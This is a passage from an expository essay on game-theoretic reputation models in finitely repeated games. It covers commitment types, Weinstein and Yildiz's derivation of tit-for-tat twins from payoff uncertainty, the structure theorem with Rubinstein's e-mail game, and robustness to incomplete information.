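In the table's fourth row, the type determines the level of cooperation for most of the game, but cooperation also breaks down near the end, which the modeller did not build into the type. The committed player would cooperate with a cooperator through the last round. Normal players stop earlier because the remaining rounds are worth too little to them to justify protecting a reputation.

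### What rationality leaves open

Rational players update their prior by Bayes' rule and choose a best reply to the resulting beliefs, but neither step determines the prior itself. The prior matters a great deal because a player can't build a reputation for being a type to which the others assign zero probability, however long the player imitates that type.

Kreps and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was to admit a small amount of the "right kind" of incomplete information. They defended tit-for-tat as simple and natural, and noted that it had won a tournament of prisoner's dilemma strategies run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. These are reasons to take tit-for-tat seriously, but they don't follow from the assumption that players are rational. Wolitzky considers it natural for players to assign a small probability to an opponent having very different preferences or strategies.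 That justifies including some unusual type, but not any particular one.

So the second premise is also true, but many predictions in economics depend on facts that don't follow from rationality. The demand for coffee, for example, depends on how much people like it. Nobody complains that the theory of demand predicts only what its assumed tastes build in, because economists can estimate tastes from what people buy. The objection to reputation models therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can do the same for types.

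### Can anyone measure the types?

In some games, the probabilities that matter are far too small to measure. Suppose that each competitor in the chain-store game gains 1 if the chain accommodates it, loses 1 if the chain fights, and gets 0 by staying out. The chain gains more from deterring a competitor than it loses from a fight, and there is a small chance that it is committed to fighting every competitor. In the last town, a normal chain has no reason to fight, so the competitor stays out only if the chance that the chain is committed exceeds 1/2. In the town before that, a normal chain will sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so any chance above 1/4 is enough to keep the competitor out. The threshold halves with each additional town. Wolitzky gives the general version, in which the threshold shrinks by a constant factor.

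With 20 towns, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights entry keeps competitors out of the first 11, and a one-in-a-million chance keeps them out of the first. If the chance is zero, they enter every town. No realistic record of how chains have behaved could distinguish one in a million from zero.

Even measuring what players believe about each other's types may not be enough to predict how they will play. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which player 1 is normal and player 2 knows it, but player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 then plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that player 2 is deceived. Player 2 pretends to be deceived, because both do better that way. In another case, player 1 also knows that player 2 knows, but player 2 isn't sure of this, and cooperation still follows. The sequence of cases could continue indefinitely. If an economist asked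 these players whether player 1 might be a tit-for-tat player, both would say no, and the economist would wrongly predict that they will defect.

But economists can learn about the types indirectly, without finding the rare committed players, because normal players imitate them. If the possible type is tit-for-tat and player 2 defects once early in a long game, player 1 returns to cooperation as soon as player 2 does. If the possible type punishes forever, the same defection ends cooperation for good. The two models predict the same behavior as long as everyone cooperates, but an experimenter could tell them apart by watching what normal players do after a defection.

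Kreps and colleagues developed their 1982 model to explain experiments in which players often cooperated for some time and earned more than backward induction predicts. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Benoît and Krishna add that incomplete-information models fit the way people play near the end better than infinitely repeated games do, because those games give little reason to expect behaviour to change as the last round approaches. These findings support the idea that people cooperate because they think an opponent might reciprocate. They are much weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular, because several types produce cooperation that breaks down late.

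The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is convincing for a one-in-a-million chance in a market that economists can observe only once, but much less convincing for a game that experimenters can run hundreds of times. Even if experimenters knew the types, they could predict behaviour only by assuming that the players share the prior and play an equilibrium of the resulting game. Kreps later argued in *Game Theory and Economic Modelling* that game theory is weakest at establishing when equilibrium analysis applies.

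### Three claims about types and payoffs

Discussions of the 1986 theorem often run together three claims:

- For every target payoff, some type supports it in at least one equilibrium.
- A single set of types supports many different payoffs, each in a different equilibrium.
- A particular type forces nearly the same payoff in every equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorems show only that for every target, some type supports it. The results for the types in the table are stronger, because with any one of those types, all sequential equilibria give nearly the same average payoffs.

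A second model in the 1982 paper shows how a type can support cooperation without forcing it. Each player now has a small chance of preferring mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. In the dilemma used here, such a player might get 4 instead of 6 from defecting while the opponent cooperates. Kreps and colleagues found an equilibrium in which normal players cooperate until the last few rounds. But in another, everyone always defects, because even a player who prefers mutual cooperation does best to defect against a defector. They suggest that one might prefer the cooperative equilibrium because it is more efficient, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees it. If only one player might have these unusual payoffs, normal players defect throughout in the only sequential equilibrium.

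The complaint that reputation models predict only what their types build in is most accurate when a type forces an outcome, because choosing the type then determines the prediction. If the types leave many equilibria open, the modeller must also choose an equilibrium to get a definite prediction, as in an infinitely repeated game.

### Judging equilibria by the irrationality they need

Fudenberg and Maskin thought reputation models were still useful despite their result, because one can argue for or against equilibria "on the basis of the type of irrationality needed to support them". In the table, a payoff of 5 each requires only that an opponent might return cooperation and punish defection. The lopsided payoffs require that an opponent might defect every other round and punish anyone who doesn't accept this. Someone who thinks the first type is much more common than the second has a reason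 to expect equal payoffs. The infinitely repeated game provides no such reason, since it supports both outcomes without any irrational players.

Benoît and Krishna reject this defence. Their unusual player is indifferent among all outcomes and can support every target payoff. They fix the probability of this type and the length of the game before a target is chosen. As the game grows longer and the players more patient, and the probability of indifference then shrinks to zero, the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole set of feasible payoffs at or above the effective minmax. Since no payoff requires a special kind of irrationality, they call it a mistake to think that outcomes can be distinguished by the irrationality they require.

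The example relies on the unusual player being exactly indifferent to the ordinary payoffs. If that player instead cared about them a thousandth as much as a normal player does, they would act just like a normal player, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change their choices. Backward induction would then rule out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma again. The modeller could avoid this by giving the player a slight taste for punishment, but would then have to choose which actions the player wants to punish, and the example was supposed to make such a choice of type unnecessary.

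The general argument works without exact indifference, however, because it needs only an endgame with two equilibria, one of which is better for every player. The small chance that each player enjoys mutual cooperation provides such a pair, with normal players getting nearly 5 per round in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. If the players are uncertain about this only in the final stretch of the game, and that stretch is long enough, the threat of playing the worse equilibrium there can support any individually rational payoffs in the earlier rounds. Small changes to the unusual player's payoffs, such as from 4 to 3.9 or 4.1, don't affect the argument.

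This is a serious problem for Fudenberg and Maskin's defence as stated, but a narrower version still holds. The possibility of an indifferent opponent is compatible with cooperation, permanent defection and almost everything in between, so it gives no reason to expect any of them. The possibility of a tit-for-tat opponent rules out permanent defection in a long game. Good reasons to believe in that possibility are therefore also reasons to expect cooperation, provided there are no other unusual types. The outcomes that a plausible type excludes matter much more here than the outcomes it can support.

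The condition about other types is hard to meet, since someone who thinks an opponent might play tit-for-tat will probably think other plans possible too. Wolitzky thinks this may answer the whole objection, because type spaces tailored to a target may be unusual, and models with a wide range of types may still give sharp predictions. His main examples have one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived opponents. He says that games in which two long-lived players both build reputations are subtle and not well understood, and Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player theorem is about such games.

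## Can commitment types be derived from ordinary uncertainty about payoffs?

A modeller could avoid choosing commitment types by deriving them from players' uncertainty about each other's costs and tastes. Such uncertainty is common, and few critics would object to a model that assumed only this. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that it can produce a player who follows tit-for-tat or any other fixed plan in any finitely repeated game, but their proof relies on players who don't know their own payoffs.

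### Why unusual payoffs are not enough

Changing the stage payoffs directly can turn player 1 into someone who always cooperates, but not into someone who plays tit-for-tat. This follows from backward induction. Suppose player 1 has unusual stage payoffs and knows them, and everyone knows player 2 is normal. In the last round, player 2 defects. Player 1 compares the payoffs from C and D against a defector, which don't depend on earlier play. But tit-for-tat requires C in the last round if player 2 cooperated in the round before, and D otherwise.

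The same then holds in every earlier round, so player 1 always cooperates or always defects, unless the two actions give exactly the same payoff. Kreps and colleagues recognised in 1982 that their tit-for-tat player therefore needs payoffs "that cut across stages".

The argument fails if player 1 does not know which action gives it the higher payoff. Player 2's earlier moves can then affect player 1's last choice by providing evidence about player 1's own payoffs.

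### The equivalence result

Weinstein and Yildiz start with a finitely repeated game in which player 1 is normal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a commitment type. For any ε′ greater than ε, they construct a second game in which all types can play any plan and maximise the sum of their stage payoffs, and everyone knows this. The new game replaces each commitment type with a type they call its twin, whose only rationalizable plan is the one the commitment type had to follow.

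A plan is rationalizable if it remains after repeatedly removing plans that are not a best reply to any belief the player could reasonably hold. Weinstein and Yildiz use the weakest known version of rationalizability, so a type with only one rationalizable plan follows that plan in every equilibrium.

Both players are normal with probability 1 − ε′ in the new game, and normal players have the same beliefs about their opponent's behaviour as before. If ε is 0.01, a normal player 2 still believes there is a 0.01 chance that player 1 will play tit-for-tat, but now player 1 would choose to do so. The normal players therefore face the same decisions in both games and have the same equilibrium strategies.

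For sequential equilibrium, the equivalence needs the belief restriction mentioned earlier. A twin who departed from tit-for-tat could do anything afterwards, so Weinstein and Yildiz assume player 2 believes that anyone who departs from every possible plan is normal. They extend the result to any number of players and to commitment types that randomise. It therefore covers the types in Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 4, as long as those types randomise enough that no important deviation proves a player is normal.

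### A tit-for-tat twin in three rounds

A three-round dilemma is long enough to show how a twin works. Suppose that the twin's payoff depends only on its own action, but that it doesn't know which action is better and doesn't see its payoffs until the game ends. It believes that player 2's first two moves will reveal the answer:

| Player 2's first two moves | What the twin gains per round from C instead of D |
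|---|---|
| C, C | 7 |
| C, D | −1 |
| D, C | 1 |
| D, D | −3 |

The twin considers the four cases equally likely. At first it expects to gain 1 from cooperating, the average of the four numbers, so it starts with C. If player 2 cooperates, the expected gain rises to 3 and the twin cooperates again. If player 2 defects, the expected gain falls to −1 and the twin defects. After the second round, the twin knows which case it is in, and the gain from cooperating is always positive if player 2's latest move was C and negative if it was D. A player who wants only to choose the better action therefore plays tit-for-tat.

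The twin might still depart from the plan if it could learn more by doing so. To prevent this, player 2 must repeat its first move if the twin defects in the first round, so that the twin learns nothing from the second move. The model therefore needs four extra types of player 2, here called informants, who have their own reasons to behave this way.

Two of the informants know their best action and never change it. The other two learn theirs from player 1's first move. They think player 1 is equally likely to always cooperate or always defect, in each case because player 1 prefers that action. The informant who plays C and then D would lose 1 per round by cooperating if player 1 is the cooperator, and gain 3 per round if player 1 is the defector. Cooperating is better on average, so this informant starts with C, then switches to D if player 1 cooperated and stays with C if player 1 defected.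 Reversing the signs of these payoffs gives the informant who plays D and then C.

The example needs seven new types: the twin, the four informants and the two simple types of player 1. It simplifies the recipe that *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) gives for plans that a player could follow by learning in this way.

### Fitting the twin into the prior

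So far, the twin expects to meet only informants. A normal player 2, however, must give a probability of 0.01 to meeting the twin. If all beliefs come from one prior, the twin must also expect to meet normal opponents. Weinstein and Yildiz use the following prior, shown here for ε = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.011:

| Who is playing | Prior probability | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal players | 1 − ε′ | 0.98900 |
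| The twin and a normal player 2 | ε(1 − ε′)/(1 − ε) | 0.00999 |
| Types from the new group, including the twin with an informant | (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε) | 0.00101 |

A normal player 2 can only be in one of the first two cases, so its chance of facing the twin is 0.00999/(0.98900 + 0.00999), which is 0.01 as required. The twin is at least 90% sure that player 2 is normal, because the second case is about ten times as likely as the whole of the third.

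This would normally change the twin's behaviour, since a normal player 2 does not behave like an informant. Weinstein and Yildiz prevent that change by giving the twin a payoff of 0 from every outcome when player 2 is normal. The twin doesn't know which kind of player 2 it faces, but its choices affect its payoff only if player 2 is an informant, so it chooses as if that were certain.

The informants' beliefs must also be consistent with the prior. Since the twin thinks it may meet them, they must think they may meet the twin. The same trick works again in the three-round example. Suppose each informant meets each simple type 100 times as often as it meets the twin, and gets 0 from every outcome when it meets the twin. The informants then behave as before. The twin is now about 99.95% sure that it faces a normal player, but bases its whole plan on the other 0.05%. For the general case, Weinstein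 and Yildiz use a theorem by Barton Lipman, which lets them reproduce as many levels of the players' beliefs about each other as the argument needs.

A normal player 2 who meets the twin is therefore playing someone whose real payoffs are the same whatever happens. Benoît and Krishna's unusual player is also indifferent among all outcomes, but it knows this and is willing to follow any plan. The twin is willing to follow only one plan because it thinks its choices might affect its payoffs. The twin need not be exactly indifferent, since Weinstein and Yildiz show that sufficiently small changes to the new types' payoffs and beliefs leave its plan unchanged, provided the normal players' beliefs stay the same.

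### Plans that learning cannot explain

Learning alone cannot explain some plans. The alternating player in the earlier comparison starts with C and defects in the second round whatever player 2 does. Someone who expects to prefer defecting after seeing either of player 2's moves should already prefer it before seeing the move. A player motivated only by learning would therefore have defected from the start.

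To cover such plans, Weinstein and Yildiz give the twin a second motive. The twin benefits when player 2 takes a particular action, and believes that player 2 will take it in the last round if the twin has followed the plan. This benefit is worth much more to the twin than what it gains by choosing the better action for itself. In a 20-round game, the twin's own action accounts for less than 1/39 of its highest possible stage payoff.

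Rewards can't influence the twin's choice in the last round, because no rounds follow. But by then the twin has learned from player 2's moves which of its actions is better, and Weinstein and Yildiz choose its beliefs so that the better action is always the one the plan prescribes.

### How much must payoffs vary?

The construction requires some players to think that payoffs may differ greatly from those of the original game. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove an opposing result for dominance-solvable stage games, in which repeatedly removing actions that are never a best reply leaves each player with one action. If everyone knows that all stage payoffs lie within a certain small distance of the original ones, then in the only sequential equilibrium all types play the stage game's solution in every round. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the game or on the players' other beliefs.

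To see why, suppose someone departs from the solution for the last time. Everyone will play the solution from then on whether or not they depart, so any gain from departing must be immediate. Small changes in payoffs are not enough to create such a gain.

In the dilemma, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If each payoff can change by less than 0.5, defecting remains better, and normal players never cooperate, even in a game of a million rounds. By contrast, any fixed chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player, however small, produces cooperation if the game is long enough.

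Changes above 0.5 are necessary but may not be enough. In the second 1982 model, an unusual player might get 4 instead of 6 from exploiting a cooperator, but permanent defection is still an equilibrium. Whenever everyone knows that the best reply to a defector is to defect, all types can defect forever in equilibrium, whatever else they are unsure about. Tit-for-tat therefore can't be any type's only rationalizable plan. A tit-for-tat twin requires a model in which cooperating with a defector might give a higher payoff than defecting.

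Moderate generosity can produce such payoffs. Suppose a player values each point the opponent receives at w points of their own. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 6w and defecting 1 + w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 5 + 5w and defecting 6. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is more than 1/5. A player this generous provides enough variation in payoffs. It is easy to believe that such players exist, but harder to believe that a player has to learn from an opponent's moves whether they themselves are generous.

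### Players who know their own payoffs

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, use the term "personal types" for models in which each player's payoffs depend only on that player's own private information. One player's information may still be correlated with another's, perhaps because they went to the same school. Without the restriction to personal types, a player can know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that allowing this may seem too permissive.

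They illustrate the difference with a game in which player 1 can either end the game or let player 2 choose between U and D. Player 2 normally prefers U, so a threat to play D isn't credible. But if player 1 might know something about player 2's payoffs, player 2 can take being allowed to move as a sign that D is better this time, which makes the threat credible. This can't happen if player 2 already knows that U is better.

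A player who knows their own payoffs can still be committed to tit-for-tat if those payoffs can depend on the whole history of play. Weinstein and Yildiz instead keep the assumption that a player's payoff is the sum of stage payoffs, and drop the assumption that players know their own payoffs. They left open whether one can derive every commitment type under both assumptions.

Ordinary uncertainty about payoffs can produce some commitment types. In a two-round dilemma, suppose player 1 gets 4 instead of 6 from exploiting a cooperator, knows this, and thinks player 2 has a 0.6 chance of always cooperating and a 0.4 chance of always defecting. Cooperating in the first round has an expected payoff of 3, and defecting has 2.8. After that round, player 1 knows what player 2 will do and does best to copy it. This plan is tit-for-tat only because the game is so short. In a longer game, player 1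 would also need a reason to copy the last move of opponents who switch between cooperating and defecting.

The prior creates another difficulty. A twin who knows its payoffs can't be indifferent against normal opponents alone, so it has to take them into account. Normal opponents defect in the last round and are at least nine times as likely as informants in the numerical example. A twin with the payoffs just described might therefore defect in the last round too, even if player 2 has just cooperated.

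The question still appears to be open. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, characterises which plans can become a type's only rationalizable plan after small changes in beliefs, for any assumption about what players know about payoffs. One could in principle apply this theory to the repeated dilemma with personal types, but Wang applies it to signalling games and games in which players may not see each other's actions. The theory also doesn't require beliefs to come from a common prior, so it might resolve the first difficulty but not the second.

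Economists know more about personal types in other kinds of repeated games. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) studies a patient seller who privately knows how much they would gain by betraying short-sighted buyers. Every type of seller is tempted, so none is committed to honesty. The only part of the buyers' beliefs that affects the most each type can earn in equilibrium is the smallest gain they consider possible. A modeller must still choose that smallest gain, but doesn't need to specify a plan or the probability of each type.

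*Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (Salomon and Forges, 2015) studies infinitely repeated games between two players who privately know their own payoffs. If the players don't discount the future and suitable punishments exist, every Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs as one in which the players fully reveal their types. This result fails with discounting. Neither paper covers games between two long-lived players with a known last round.

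### From plans to beliefs

The equivalence result answers the complaint that reputation models depend on irrational players. Because of it, the two kinds of model are also almost impossible to tell apart by watching people play. Weinstein and Yildiz show that their outcome probabilities differ by at most (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε). In the numerical example, this bound is about one game in a thousand, and the modeller can make it as small as they like.

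The result is less successful at explaining where tit-for-tat players come from. The idea is plausible, since a newcomer to a market might copy an established rival who seems to know what is profitable. But the twin needs a separate informant for every sequence of moves it might see, so a game of n rounds needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ informants, or 524,288 for 20 rounds. The earlier argument that player 1 imitates tit-for-tat at ε = 0.01 applies only when more than 352 rounds remain, and a game of that length would need more than 10¹⁰⁵ informants. A simpler construction may exist, but this one is better understood as a proof of what is consistent with rationality than as a description of how people think.

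This derivation also does not narrow the choice of types, since the modeller still has to choose beliefs instead of plans. Each commitment type in the earlier comparison has a counterpart that can replace it without changing the normal players' behaviour. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their models have the same sensitivity to types that Fudenberg and Maskin exploited.

This would be progress if the beliefs were easier to study than the plans. Economists can often estimate payoffs, but Weinstein and Yildiz use the same simple family of stage payoffs to build twins for every plan. A tit-for-tat twin and an alternating twin can agree about which payoffs are possible and differ only in what they expect to learn from player 2. Evidence about payoffs could rule out reputation effects entirely, by showing that everyone knows the payoffs in the dilemma can't change by as much as 0.5. If larger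 changes are possible, an economist can't determine from that evidence alone whether to expect tit-for-tat or alternation.

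## Does allowing every possible type restore a prediction?

If evidence can't single out a set of types, a modeller could allow every type and keep only the predictions that still hold. Weinstein and Yildiz studied this approach before they constructed their tit-for-tat twins, and found that very few predictions hold. When every type is allowed, a typical type has only one rationalizable plan, but that plan depends on details of the type's beliefs that no economist could observe.

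### Beliefs about beliefs

Allowing every type means allowing every belief hierarchy, the regress of beliefs that Harsanyi avoided writing out. A hierarchy lists a player's beliefs about the payoffs (first-order beliefs), about the payoffs and the other player's first-order beliefs (second-order beliefs), and so on. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed the universal type space, which contains every hierarchy whose levels are consistent with each other. If there is no uncertainty about a game, each player's type is one point in this space, the hierarchy in which the payoffs are common knowledge.

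Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game shows why higher-order beliefs matter. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz use a version in which two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks gets θ if the other also attacks and θ − 1 otherwise, while a player who doesn't attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, attacking is worthwhile only if a player is at least 60% sure that the other will attack. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to attack, and also for neither to attack.

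Suppose instead that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and that only player 1 learns which. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and the computers keep acknowledging each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost.

If θ is −0.4, player 1 does not attack, because attacking can only lead to a loss. A player 2 who receives nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4, and so does not attack either. If player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but gets no reply, either the message was lost (probability 1/2) or it arrived and the reply was lost (probability 1/4). Player 1 therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 received nothing and will not attack, so player 1 does not attack. The same calculation applies to a player 2 who received one message and heard nothing more, and so on along the chain, so nobody attacks, however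 many messages get through.

If the alternative to 0.4 is 1.2 instead of −0.4, the conclusion reverses. At 1.2, attacking is better whatever the other player does. Every later player is then at least 2/3 sure that the other will attack, so everyone attacks.

A player whose computer has sent and received 20 messages in total knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows this, and so on through 20 orders. An economist who asked only about those 20 orders could not tell which of the two models the player was in, or whether θ was common knowledge. Yet the player must stay put in one model, must attack in the other, and could do either under common knowledge.

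Two types are close up to order k if their first k orders of belief are nearly the same. Weinstein and Yildiz use this notion because an economist can learn about only finitely many orders. They add that the players themselves have probably only partly worked out their beliefs.

### The structure theorem

The e-mail game illustrates a general result, the structure theorem. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a model with finitely many types, then for every k there is a type close to the original type up to order k for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The theorem assumes richness, which means that for every action there are possible payoffs that make it the best choice whatever the others do. In the e-mail game, θ = −0.4 and θ = 1.2 provide those payoffs.

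To construct a type for whom attacking is the only option when θ is 0.4, the proof starts with a type A₀ who is certain that θ is 1.2 and therefore attacks. Type A₁ is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the opponent is A₀, so it expects an attack and attacks too. Its first-order belief is the same as under common knowledge, but its belief about the opponent's belief is different. Type A₂ is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the opponent is A₁, so its first two orders of belief are the same as under common knowledge. Repeating this step gives a type Aₖ whose first k orders of belief match common knowledge but who still has to attack.

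In other games, an action may be a best reply only to a belief that gives probability to several combinations of payoffs and opposing actions. The proof keeps those probabilities and replaces each opposing action with a type that has to take it. If the action only ties with another, the proof breaks the tie by slightly raising the probability of payoffs that favour the action. The result doesn't depend on players having different priors, since Weinstein and Yildiz also prove it for models with a common prior.

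The theorem undermines any rule for choosing among rationalizable outcomes. Suppose a theorist always selects the equilibrium that is best for both players, and so predicts an attack when θ is 0.4. For some nearby type, staying put is the only rationalizable action, so the theorist must predict that this type stays put. Since the theorist can't tell the two types apart, they can't rely on either prediction. Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable action avoid this problem, and the theorist could have made those without the rule.

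Types with only one rationalizable action form an open and dense set, meaning that small enough changes in their beliefs leave that action unchanged and that every other type has such types arbitrarily close to it. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that a set can be large in this sense without having high probability, so types with several rationalizable actions are not necessarily improbable.

### Two rounds of the dilemma

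In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the theorem changes nothing because only defection is rationalizable and nearby types also defect. The result is different with just two rounds.

The richness assumption can't hold in its original form when a game has several moves, because two plans that differ only at a point play never reaches give the same payoff. Yi-Chun Chen found a weaker assumption that extends the theorem to finite dynamic games. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, then extended the theorem to infinite games and used the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma to show what it leaves out.

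Tit-for-tat is rationalizable in that game even when the payoffs are common knowledge. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent will defect first and then copy the player's own first move. Opening with C earns 0 in the first round, but the opponent then cooperates and the player can earn 6 by defecting. Opening with D earns only 1 in each round. Tit-for-tat opens with C and answers a defection with D, so it is a best reply. Tit-for-tat would also cooperate in the last round if the opponent had opened with C, which would be a mistake, but the player is certain that the opponent will open with D.

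The structure theorem therefore guarantees a nearby type for which tit-for-tat is the only rationalizable plan. Weinstein and Yildiz construct one using alternative stage payoffs, under which a player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the opponent does. With a small probability of 0.01, the construction needs these types:

| Type | Belief with probability 0.99 | Belief with probability 0.01 | Only rationalizable plan |
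|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Dilemma payoffs; opponent is a defector | Dilemma payoffs; opponent always cooperates | Always D |
| Copier | Dilemma payoffs; opponent is a defector | Alternative payoffs; opponent always cooperates | D, then copy |
| Tit-for-tat player | Dilemma payoffs; opponent is a copier | Alternative payoffs; opponent always cooperates | C, then copy |

The defectors form a chain in which each believes the opponent is probably the next one down. A longer chain makes the dilemma payoffs nearly certain at more orders of belief.

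A copier becomes certain of the dilemma payoffs and defects if the opponent opens with D, but becomes certain of the alternative payoffs and cooperates if the opponent opens with C. The tit-for-tat player draws the same conclusions in the second round but expects to face a copier, so opening with C is worth 5.96 in total and opening with D is worth 1.99.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and the payoffs are in fact those of the dilemma. Both open with C. Each had thought the other had only a 0.01 probability of doing this, and each now wrongly concludes that cooperating gives the higher payoff. They cooperate again, although each began 99% sure that it would defect in the second round.

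Any other construction would also involve this surprise. A player cooperates in the last round only if the opponent's first move has persuaded it that the payoffs are unusual, and a player who is nearly certain that they are normal can't expect to be persuaded otherwise. For example, if seeing C must raise the probability of unusual payoffs from 0.01 to at least 1/2, the player can't have given C a probability above 0.02. In the 1982 model, by contrast, normal players cooperate because they expect the opponent to cooperate in return.

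### A folk theorem that no refinement can narrow

Weinstein and Yildiz therefore considered nearby types who also expect the outcome that their plans produce. A plan can be the only rationalizable one for such types if and only if players follow it in some Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with types for whom the equilibrium plans are the only rationalizable ones, whatever payoffs that requires. It then builds a chain in which each new type thinks it very likely that the payoffs are the ordinary ones and the opponent is the previous type in the chain. The new type assigns the small remaining probability to what a starting type believes. The equilibrium plan is a best reply in the likely case, because the opponent is following the equilibrium, and the only best reply in the unlikely case, so it is the only best reply overall.

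Applied to infinitely repeated games, this gives what they call an unrefinable folk theorem. For any target payoffs in the interior of the individually rational set, if the players are patient enough, there are types arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the game who each have only one rationalizable plan. These types all expect average payoffs as near to the target as the modeller likes. In the dilemma, the only rationalizable plan gives some nearby types expected payoffs near (5,5), others payoffs near (3,3), and others payoffs near (5.5, 2.5).

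The theorem still holds if everyone knows that the stage payoffs are the same in every round and that total payoffs are their discounted sum, and is unsure only what the stage payoffs are. The nearby types then learn about their own payoffs from the opponent's moves, as the tit-for-tat twins do. In this version, the plan is unique only up to a date, which the modeller can set as late as they like.

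Even subgame perfection does not narrow the predictions when every type is allowed. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and each round of delay multiplies the dollar's value by δ. The only subgame-perfect outcome is immediate agreement, with the first proposer getting 1/(1 + δ), or about 53 cents if δ is 0.9. But every division at every date is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium in which both players refuse all other terms. Theorists dismiss those equilibria because the refusals are not credible. Weinstein and Yildiz show that, in a version with finitely many possible divisions, each outcome is the only rationalizable one for some nearby types.

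Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem is stronger than the 1986 theorem in one respect, because Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee only that the target is one equilibrium among possibly many. But its payoffs were already equilibrium payoffs of the infinite game, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin produced payoffs that no equilibrium of the original finite game could give. Weinstein and Yildiz also keep the game fixed and reduce the doubt, instead of lengthening the game with the doubt held fixed as Fudenberg and Maskin did. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium, so Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem does not provide nearby types who must cooperate and also expect cooperation.

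The two theorems also use different measures of doubt. If each player is independently normal with probability 0.99, a normal player is 99% sure that the opponent is normal, 99% sure that the opponent is normal and equally sure, and so on at every order. In the e-mail game, the unusual payoffs have prior probability 1/2, and only players who have exchanged many messages hold beliefs close to common knowledge.

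### Keeping unusual payoffs improbable

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) keep the prior probability of unusual payoffs small. They call a Nash equilibrium robust if every incomplete-information game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. This excludes both e-mail models.

With θ at 0.4, staying put is robust in this sense but attacking is not. Behaviour spreads along a chain of cases like the one in the e-mail game, and each player weighs two neighbouring cases, one nearer the start and one further along. Players attack only if they are at least 60% sure that the opponent will, so for attacking to spread, each case can be at most two-thirds as likely as the one before. The whole chain is then at most three times as likely as its first case. Attacking can therefore spread to everyone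 only if the prior probability that somebody is unsure of the payoffs is at least 1/3.

A player stays put if there is at least a 40% chance that the opponent will. Each case in a chain can then be up to 1.5 times as likely as the one before, so a chain that starts from a one-in-a-million case can grow to cover nearly all the probability. Kajii and Morris prove more generally that an equilibrium is robust if the levels of confidence it requires from the players add up to less than 1. Here staying put requires 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it is robust, while attacking requires 1.2 and does not meet the condition. Some games have no robust equilibrium.

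Limiting the prior still allows a 1% chance of a tit-for-tat opponent, but a related result helps explain why that chance has such a large effect. In *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, Kajii and Morris study when a change of prior barely affects equilibrium payoffs if players may choose approximately best replies. The two priors must assign similar probabilities to all events, and it must usually be nearly common knowledge that they lead to similar beliefs.

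In the long dilemma, suppose both normal players always defect and player 1 has a 0.01 chance of playing tit-for-tat. Player 2 then gives up at most about 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 per round by never trying to cooperate. Permanent defection is therefore still an approximate equilibrium, however long the game is. The 1982 result excludes it because fully rational players would not pass up even 0.04 per round.

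### Fresh doubts in every round

Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, apply the same idea to infinitely repeated games. In each round, payoffs have a small chance of being unusual, independently of earlier rounds. An equilibrium is robust if every game in which this chance is small enough has an equilibrium that prescribes nearly the same behaviour after every history.

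They show that one can check this one round at a time, by adding the value of future play to the current payoffs and asking whether the prescribed actions are robust in the resulting one-shot game. Take the threat of permanent defection in the dilemma. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4/(1 − δ) more than permanent mutual defection, while defecting is worth 5 more. Against a defector, cooperating loses 1. Cooperation is robust if the advantage in the first case exceeds the loss in the second:

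4/(1 − δ) − 5 > 1,

so δ must exceed 1/3. Without any doubt about payoffs, 1/5 was enough.

Another punishment removes the difference. If only one player defects, that player must then cooperate while the other defects for a random number of rounds, after which both return to cooperation. This compensates the victim of a defection, so cooperating is better even for a player who fears the opponent is about to defect. With the payoffs used here, this punishment makes cooperation robust whenever δ exceeds 1/5.

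The result is different if a player loses a lot by being exploited. Suppose that a player who cooperates with a defector gets −9 instead of 0. When payoffs are common knowledge, the threat of permanent defection still sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/5. But at δ = 0.5, a player who accepted one round of exploitation would lose 10 relative to mutual defection and could recover less than 5 of that later in any equilibrium. Chassang and Takahashi prove that permanent defection is then the only robust equilibrium. If some equilibrium leads a player to accept a round of exploitation, nearly all equilibrium payoffs are robust.

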